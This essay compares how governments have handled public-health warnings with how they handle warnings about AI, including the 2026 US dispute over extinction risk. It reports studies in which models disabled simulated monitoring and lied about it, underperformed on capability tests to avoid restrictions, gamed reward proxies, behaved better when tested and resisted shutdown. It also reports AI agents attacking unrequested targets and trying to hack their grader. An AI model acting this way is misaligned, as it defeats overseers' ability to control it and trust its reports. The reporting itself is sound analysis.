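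Doctors vaccinated about 45 million people from October. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, but reports arrived of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues at the CDC later counted 532 patients who had fallen ill after vaccination. They estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one case per 100,000 doses, which for 45 million people comes to:

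45,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = about 450 cases

The other 80 or so would probably have fallen ill anyway. Between 25 and 32 of the vaccinated patients died, depending on the count.

Heeding the warning may have been reasonable despite the outcome. If a pandemic had a 2 percent chance of happening and would have killed 100,000 Americans, the expected toll was 2,000 deaths. A vaccine that prevented only a tenth of those would have saved 200 lives on average, far more than the campaign took. But Alexander's proposal to stockpile the vaccine had a better balance of risks. It would have kept most of the benefit, though with some delay, and would not have exposed 45 million people to a vaccine for a disease that might never arrive. Ford's advisers accepted a credible warning and then chose a response that was hard to scale back as the evidence changed.

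### What these cases cannot show

The cases differ both in whether the warning was right and in what the government did:

| | The harm was real | The harm did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Government accepted the warning | Thailand's use of AZT in pregnancy | Swine flu, 1976 |
| Government rejected the warning | South Africa, Tanzania, Brazil | Wakefield's claim about MMR |

The United States since 2025 belongs partly in the lower left, because the government has kept recommending the measles vaccine while its health secretary casts doubt on vaccines.

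Every rejection of a sound warning described here involved dissident experts or an appeal to identity. This is weak evidence of how dangerous those factors are, because the cases were chosen for ending in rejection. Suppose 100 governments receive a sound warning, dissidents approach 90 of them, and four governments reject it, all after listening to dissidents. A researcher who studies those four will find dissidents every time, although only 4.4 percent of the governments that dissidents approached rejected the warning. Even if dissidents made no difference, there would be a 65 percent chance that all four rejections fell among those 90 governments.

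Something similar happened with Covid-19. Doctors who promoted hydroxychloroquine had a worldwide audience online, but most governments did not build their policy around the drug.

Michael Bayerlein and colleagues compared 42 countries and found that in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, deaths rose about 18 percent above normal under populist governments and 8 percent elsewhere. This is some evidence that political identity matters, because populist leaders present themselves as defending ordinary people against elites, including experts. But a government can be populist without rejecting warnings. Few of the 42 governments were populist, and the countries also differed in wealth, age and how early the virus reached them. The study cannot separate the effect of dissident experts from that of identity or cost.

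Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. Tanzania changed its policy within months of Hassan becoming president, and Brazilian towns under the same national government behaved differently depending on how they had voted. Both suggest that a leader's own position has a large effect, although vaccines were also becoming available when Hassan took office.

The historical record is also a biased sample of warnings. People remember the warnings that governments wrongly rejected and the false alarms that did visible harm, such as the swine flu campaign. When a government heeds a sound warning and nothing happens, few people write about it, and some conclude that the warning was exaggerated.

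## How credible are the warnings about AI?

A government is wrong to dismiss a warning only if the warning was sound, and good scientists can warn of things that never happen, as they did with swine flu in 1976. "AI risk" covers at least four warnings, which people often treat as one. The first is that criminals or hostile states may use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The second is that AI models may deceive people or act against instructions. The third is that people may permanently lose control of AI systems, and the fourth is that AI may cause human extinction. The strength of the evidence and the level of expert agreement differ enormously among the four.

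The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviewed research published before December 2025, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Models have become much more capable since then, so its statements about what AI could not yet do are the most likely to be out of date.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Attackers already use AI. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that somebody had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. In a US competition, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some they had not planted. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell which side would gain more. They also could not prove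 that AI had caused the recent rise in attacks, because better detection would also raise the number of attacks recorded.

The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make a weapon, which is a weaker finding than showing that they would. A direct test would compare how far novices get with and without AI, but running one with a dangerous pathogen could break national laws and weapons treaties. Researchers therefore test novices on harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some experts think the difficulty of getting materials and equipment and doing the laboratory work would still stop most novices.

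Experts broadly agree that misuse could do serious harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. On average, they gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

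The forecast counted either a million deaths or $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only part of it. An expert could therefore expect a "catastrophe" from cyberattacks without expecting anyone to die.

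### Models that deceive or act against instructions

Researchers have observed AI models deceiving people in experiments. "Deception" here means behaviour that leaves people with false beliefs, whether or not the model is conscious or intends anything. In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system, then made false statements about what they had done when the researchers asked about it. In other experiments, models scored worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

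Such behaviour can arise without anyone programming it. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, but the score is only a substitute for what they want. In one study, a system trained on people's ratings of its answers got better at convincing the raters that it was right, but not at answering correctly. In another, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

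Models have also become better at distinguishing a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a safety check and then cause harm.

Both outside evaluators and the companies that make the models have reported such results. In July 2026, a United Nations panel of 40 scientists from all regions found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to Rudaw (2026), a Kurdish news outlet.

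It is less clear what the results mean for ordinary use. Researchers designed many of the experiments to provoke the behaviour, and few users tell a model to do something at all costs. Bengio and colleagues found that, as of late 2025, models did not consistently behave this way in ordinary use, and that their attempts in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or were caught by the researchers.

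### Losing control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the ability to defeat attempts to stop it, a tendency to use that ability against people's wishes, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as a cloud computing platform. The experiments on deception suggest that models can develop the tendency, at least in a simple form.

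In 2025 AI models were held back mainly by a lack of ability. They lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers to copy themselves onto. But the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At the end of 2025, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. A year later, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

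Experts disagree about whether this leads to loss of control. Some think that AI will never develop all the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it is likely enough to prepare for. The UN panel concluded that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control, and warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's abilities (United Nations, 2026). Saying that nobody can guarantee control is a much weaker claim than predicting its loss. The panel's agreement with Bengio and colleagues is also weaker evidence than a fully independent judgement would be, because Yoshua Bengio chaired one group and co-chairs the other.

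### How likely is extinction?

The warning that AI could cause human extinction has the least direct evidence and the widest disagreement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. One version of the question asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures.

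*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another project, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The concerned participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on general subjects. Neither group moved much towards the other's view.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, then told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as people intend, put the chance above 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants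 global rules*).

| Who gave the figure | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of human power | No date set | 5% (median) |
| Concerned specialists, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical forecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, after slow progress to 2030 | By 2100 | 2% |
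| The same experts | AI kills over 10% of people, after rapid progress to 2030 | By 2100 | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion of damage or similar, from AI with dangerous abilities | By 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | Within a decade | More than 10% |

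These figures are judgements, not measurements. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10 percent chances of rain by seeing whether it rained on about one in ten of those days, but there is no such check for estimates of the chance of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues state that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not real-world frequencies.

The answers also depend on who is asked. An audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, and its mean answer was 50.5 percent, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend. The same effect may apply to Hubinger, since people who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in making it safe. People in such jobs are therefore not a fair sample of the field, though Hubinger may still be right.

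Two researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, objected that it focused on how much people should worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, said the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen.

### Weinel's tests applied to AI

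Weinel's four tests are whether a claim is continuous with science, whether its originator has relevant expertise, whether research supports it, and whether specialists are still debating it. The case for doubting that AI could cause extinction is much stronger than the case for doubting that models misbehave in experiments.

The argument that AI could cause extinction is continuous with computer science. Researchers have reproduced flaws in training, and the argument concerns what those flaws would lead to in far more capable systems. Those who take it seriously include Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The research is its weakest point, because experiments support some steps of the argument but nobody can test the whole of it. Van Erven's complaint about the missing mechanism is also fair. Weinel accepts a worked-out theory as research, so the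 argument probably passes on this point, though only narrowly.

Specialists are still debating the warnings. The survey of researchers is good evidence of this, but the adversarial collaboration is poor evidence, because most of its sceptics were not AI specialists. The membership of Bengio's group is also good evidence. Its writers included Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, prominent critics of extinction forecasts or of policies based on them, and Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Despite its members' disagreements, the group produced a common account of the evidence, which Mbeki's panel never did.

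Experts therefore do disagree about the risk of extinction. A minister who consulted equal numbers of worried and sceptical AI researchers would get a reasonably fair picture of expert opinion, whereas Mbeki's evenly divided panel misrepresented opinion on HIV. A government can doubt that extinction is likely without rejecting established science, but it can't honestly claim that experts have dismissed the possibility, since more than a third of the surveyed researchers gave it at least a 10 percent chance.

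The claim that AI models have never disabled monitoring or given false accounts of their actions is hard to defend. Anyone making it would need research showing that the published experiments were wrong, and would be contradicting AI companies, which have a commercial interest in their products looking safe. The claim lacks research support, and specialists are not seriously debating it. They do still debate how often models will behave this way in ordinary use and whether the behaviour will get worse.

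People can easily confuse these questions, as Mbeki did when he treated evidence of AZT's side effects as evidence that it did more harm than good. Sceptics may cite uncertainty about extinction to cast doubt on the experiments, and campaigners may present the experiments as proof that extinction is coming.

### What the sceptics say

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, a government can learn little from the figures in the table beyond how worried various people are.

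With Bommasani, they set out a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research. But they argue its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. A hospital that buys a capable system, for example, still has to retrain staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Impressive test results may therefore be weak evidence of AI's ability to run a company or seize power. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which would help whether or not the worst forecasts are right.

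Their argument is strongest for harms that require institutions to hand power to AI, because if that happens gradually, people will have time to notice and correct failures. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because criminals can use AI against a hospital that has not adopted it, and institutions that are slow to adopt AI are also slow to repair their software. Competition could also speed up adoption. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may come under pressure to weaken safeguards, such as limits on what a system can access.

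Other sceptics question the motives behind the warnings. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies talk up future dangers to distract attention from present ones. He contrasts this with US tobacco executives, who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

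In March 2023, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and implied that only the companies could control what they had built. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning of extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed, and praised the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the Act months later.

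This sequence suggests that the companies planned it, but Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that they did. He does give a good reason to discount what they say about extinction. The case for AZT did not depend on its manufacturer's word, but it is less clear that the warnings about AI would be credible without the industry's. Russell and many others who warn about AI work in universities, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study in which most of the computer science professors had at some time taken funding or a job from a large technology company.

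People who want more evidence before regulating AI can have industry ties too. Casper and colleagues point out that a 2024 article calling for strong evidence before firm regulation had seventeen authors, five of whom had not disclosed their links to AI businesses. Companies can gain both from exaggerating distant dangers and from demanding proof of near ones, so knowing who benefits does not show which side is right.

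### What HIV had that AI lacks

By 1999 South Africans were dying of AIDS and doctors had a proven way to protect babies from HIV, so a minister could estimate how many more babies would be infected with each month of delay.

Loss of control and extinction have no victims to count and no proven remedy. Researchers can monitor a model's written reasoning, examine its internal workings or train it to deceive less. According to Bengio and colleagues, such training has reduced deception without eliminating it, and penalising a model for misbehaving can teach it to evade monitoring instead. South Africa withheld a proven HIV treatment, nevirapine, whereas a government that turns down one of these methods is rejecting something unproven. Cybercrime is closer to the HIV case because it already has victims and repairing a software flaw reliably stops attacks that depend on it.

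Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, but serious harm may occur while governments wait for conclusive evidence.

### How low should the bar be?

The philosopher Huw Price argues that governments should not wait for the usual standard of proof when the possible harm is extreme. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Price accepts that there are leading scientists on both sides, but thinks those who dismiss the danger should have to meet a much higher standard of proof. Criminal courts also put a heavier burden on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is such a serious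 mistake.

One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a danger to all of humanity, he suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

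Even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of extinction risk is far above that limit:

0.0012 ÷ 0.0000001 = 12,000

This is a crude comparison because it compares a risk over most of a century with the risk of a single flight. But it shows that, on Price's principle, a government should take the risk of extinction seriously even if it believes the sceptics.

Almost any imagined catastrophe could meet such a low threshold, because nobody can tell by intuition whether an unprecedented disaster has a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 100 million chance of happening. Weinel's tests help because they exclude claims with no research behind them.

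Price's principle can also mislead a government that considers only one of the possible harms. Mbeki compared AZT to thalidomide, and a drug that crippled a generation of children would have been a catastrophe. But he applied the low bar only to the harm the drug might do, and not to the harm HIV was already doing. With AI, too, a government has to consider what it would lose by acting, such as medical advances that a halt in development might delay. The principle is therefore a strong argument for paying attention and for cheap precautions, such as research and monitoring, but a weaker one for drastic measures, which can do serious harm themselves.

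### Can a demand for evidence prevent evidence?

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for strong evidence about AI can prevent anyone from collecting it. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so other researchers couldn't learn from it. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, because lawyers advise them that an engineer's written warning can help the other side win a lawsuit.

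Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two types of regulation. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems. "Process" rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register their most advanced models, report incidents, allow outside assessments and protect whistleblowers. In their view, weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, and in February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

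South Africa's shelved AZT pilot projects support part of this argument, since they would have tested the government's claim about cost. But Mbeki's government also delayed by asking for more evidence after trials had answered the main questions. A government can misuse research either by shelving it or by asking for more of it, so it matters whether anyone has already answered the question the government says it wants to study.

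Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The resemblance proves little by itself, because tobacco companies were casting doubt on strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction. The disagreement may also be narrower than it looks, since the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for reporting rules.

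A more serious objection is that the required evidence could mislead. If models behave better when they detect a test, a dangerous model could pass a compulsory safety assessment and gain official approval. Casper and colleagues hope that courts and the public would compare companies' reports and push them all towards better practice, but comparing reports cannot reveal a danger that every company's tests missed. Reports of incidents in ordinary use are less vulnerable because they record what a model did when nobody was testing it.

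## Do dissident experts and political identity shape how governments hear AI warnings?

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the grader that was scoring their work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Two months later, it had become part of a public argument over whether to slow AI development, in which President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

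### The argument of September 2026

The argument began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. After three years training models there and at OpenAI, he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 10 September reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Constantin. Trump was worried about losing the US lead over China, which he put at about a year.

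Two days later Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his essay, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, so models had been improving much faster since the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave when its aims differed from its developers'. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Other specialists could reasonably doubt this personal forecast.

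Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so at once. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed, and later explained that "pacing" did not mean stopping (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition to the US government (The New Indian Express, *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces*, 2026).

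On 13 September Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative" forces were raising "things that won't happen". The next day he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax, and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he suggested that the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he also called a hoax.

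That same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that the resistance to AI could come from "political people" or from China, and Huang said the president had seen through the complexities of the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reports that Huang also praised Coxon's "great courage" and said companies should slow down if they felt out of control. But he called predictions that AI would end the world "not grounded in science".

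Vice President JD Vance accepted that AI had risks but questioned the companies' motives. He found it "weird" that they were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) noted that he did not explain what he thought they hoped to gain. In the same week he told companies to stop if they thought they were building Frankenstein.

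The cabinet was divided over AI regulation. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarised a report in The Atlantic, described Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as open to regulation, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the government to stay out of the way. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, had already described this division on 2 September, before the argument. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

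### Which warnings did Trump reject?

Trump rejected two warnings that specialists still dispute, that AI could escape human control and that it could wipe out humanity. But calling them a hoax implies that the people giving them know they are false, and there is little evidence for that. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company. The many researchers who told Grace and colleagues that extinction was a real possibility may be wrong, but it is hard to see why so many would pretend.

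He did not reject every warning about AI. In one of his posts he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Earlier in 2026 his government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. The Commerce Department also runs voluntary reviews of the most capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These reviews suggest that the government does not think AI is harmless, although the ban may have had political motives.

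### Who was advising the president?

Mbeki sought out dissident scientists only after he had publicly committed himself, so it matters whom Trump listened to and when he chose them. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, names most of the main figures in the American dispute. They appear below, along with Lutnick.

| Person | Role in autumn 2026 | Earlier career | View of new AI rules |
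|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Trump's original "AI czar" | Technology executive and investor | Wary |
| Emil Michael | Senior Pentagon official | Uber executive | Wary |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Head of a financial firm | Opposed |
| Scott Kupor | Co-chair of the White House AI task force | Venture capitalist | Wary of fixed legislation |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Hedge fund manager | Open to some oversight |
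| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff, who left that autumn | Campaign manager | Open to some oversight |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence and new "AI czar" | Lawyer and financial regulator | Expected to coordinate the others |

None of them is an AI researcher. Trump did not recruit a dissident scientist like Duesberg, and the people who questioned the warnings on his behalf were mostly investors and executives. Huang is an engineer who knows the chips that AI runs on well, but that is different from studying how training shapes a model's behaviour. He is right that nobody has tested the whole argument that AI could cause human extinction, though he would be wrong if he meant that no serious scientist accepts it.

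Trump's AI policy seems to predate his advisers. In July 2024 Republicans promised in their platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump chose Sacks that December and revoked the order on his first day back in office. Sacks may still have influenced how Trump described the people giving the warnings. In November 2025, ten months before Trump's posts about a conspiracy, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" ("doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe).

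Unlike Mbeki, Trump stayed in contact with people who disagreed with him. Bessent and Wiles worked behind the scenes for some oversight, and Altman met him the week before the posts. But this contact depended on individuals. Wiles had coordinated AI policy for eight months, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reported that officials were trying to fill a gap after staff upheavals, including her departure.

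Several of the sceptics had money at stake. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 percent on the day of the telephone call because investors feared that companies would spend less on AI. Sacks has a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. A listener should discount what they say, as with Glaxo Wellcome's praise of AZT, and look for someone without the same financial interest.

Academic sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor are a better source, but their doubts about the pace of change do not support the word "hoax". Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei's company and its rivals police themselves. Citing such writers as evidence of a hoax would repeat what Brink did with papers on AZT, when he quoted the doubts and left out the conclusions.

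Some prominent scientists dismiss the danger of extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that such fears were "complete B.S." Other researchers thought Amodei's proposal was too weak. Dan Selsam of OpenAI warned that slowing down alone would not limit the long-term risk enough, because models increasingly detect when people are testing them.

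### Answering a warning by naming the people who give it

Like Mbeki, Trump repeatedly answered factual claims by describing the people who made them. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes him mocking Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and warning "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. He grouped the AI warnings with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. These remarks have no bearing on whether AI agents attacked Hugging Face or what more capable agents might do, but his supporters could see from them which side the warnings came from.

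Sacks concluded that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture. She traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available. Sacks also cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

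The donations were real, and people should know about them when judging a campaign. But the survey is weak evidence of propaganda, because China and the United States also differ in their news media and income growth. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about job losses, cheating and bias, which are not the donors' main concerns. He added that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

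Sacks used the same approach with Coxon. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested the resignation had been "orchestrated". Even if somebody had helped plan it, the claims would still need an answer.

Months earlier, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut ties with Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. In June Adam Thierer, a researcher at a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). On 2 September the commerce secretary said in an interview that the company was "back on the right side", according to Curi's *Lutnick* (2026),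 but on 14 September Trump mocked its chief executive.

Because Amodei already had a political quarrel with the administration, officials could easily treat his warning as part of it. An equally sound warning from a company on good terms with the president might have had a better hearing. Altman's case supports this only partly. He had just met Trump, and Trump did not single him out in the posts as he did Amodei, but Trump still rejected what both men were asking for.

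Political identity seems to have influenced Trump's language more than his government's work. Kupor told Curi that the administration had to show Americans it took their anxieties seriously, and also that "we need to win". Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. Mbeki's government also kept an official policy that differed from his personal view, but for years it restricted the drugs that would have made the policy effective. Nobody yet knows how seriously the American government will enforce the Accord's commitments.

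### Do Americans divide by party?

Republican and Democratic voters appear similarly worried about AI, which suggests that it has not become a matter of party loyalty. In the September 2026 polling that Hashim and colleagues collected, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17 percent of both Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters thought this was "almost certain to happen". In other polling, 60 percent of the electorate believed that AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, and 60 percent wanted the country to slow AI down to make it safe even if China got ahead.

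These figures call for some caution because Hashim and colleagues oppose Trump's policy and chose polls to show that it was unpopular. The polling also took place during a week of alarming news. People who were almost certain of humanity's destruction would presumably think about little else, but AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues, so many were probably expressing general unease. The low priority voters gave AI helps explain how a president can dismiss a warning that most of them believe. Similarly, AIDS did not cost the ANC the 2004 election.

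The Pew Research Center also found little difference between the parties in 2025, when about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had more trust in the United States to regulate AI well, probably because a Republican was president.

Some Republican politicians have contradicted Trump on AI. Senator Susan Collins of Maine called for a balance between AI's promise and its risks, and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI". Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, wants his party to give the issue more attention. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and a Democrat proposed compulsory government testing of advanced models. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Few ANC members of parliament contradicted Mbeki, whose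 party controlled their seats. American senators, by contrast, have to win their own elections, and Collins and Rogers were both in close races.

Not all Democrats have supported regulation either. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Newsom objected that it targeted the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. In Colorado in 2026, a political committee funded by Trump's allies attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres, though Trump has blamed opposition to them on conspirators.

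By late 2026 attitudes to AI had not become part of party identity the way attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines had, but they still could. Barack Obama responded to the September warnings by saying that voluntary standards would not be enough. If more leading Democrats campaign for AI regulation, Republican voters may begin to see it as a Democratic idea.

### Are the companies asking for rules that favour them?

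Vance and Sacks's suspicion was reasonable, whatever their other motives. Companies sometimes seek regulation because it will hurt their competitors more, and economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry bends the rules to its own benefit. If a law required every AI developer to pay for audits costing $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 percent. Limits on the pace of development could also protect whichever company was ahead. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, which is why Amodei says some of the coordination he wants would need government support.

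Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A reputation for caution may also be good for business. In July, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported the view that Anthropic's warnings about its own models were "pure hype", designed to present it as the only company people could trust. Huang made a similar point about cybersecurity, asking what better way there was to create demand than to create a problem.

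Amodei's history fits either explanation. He now says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to reveal much about how to make stronger ones safe. That is a sensible argument, but Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2023, and a pause would have kept it there.

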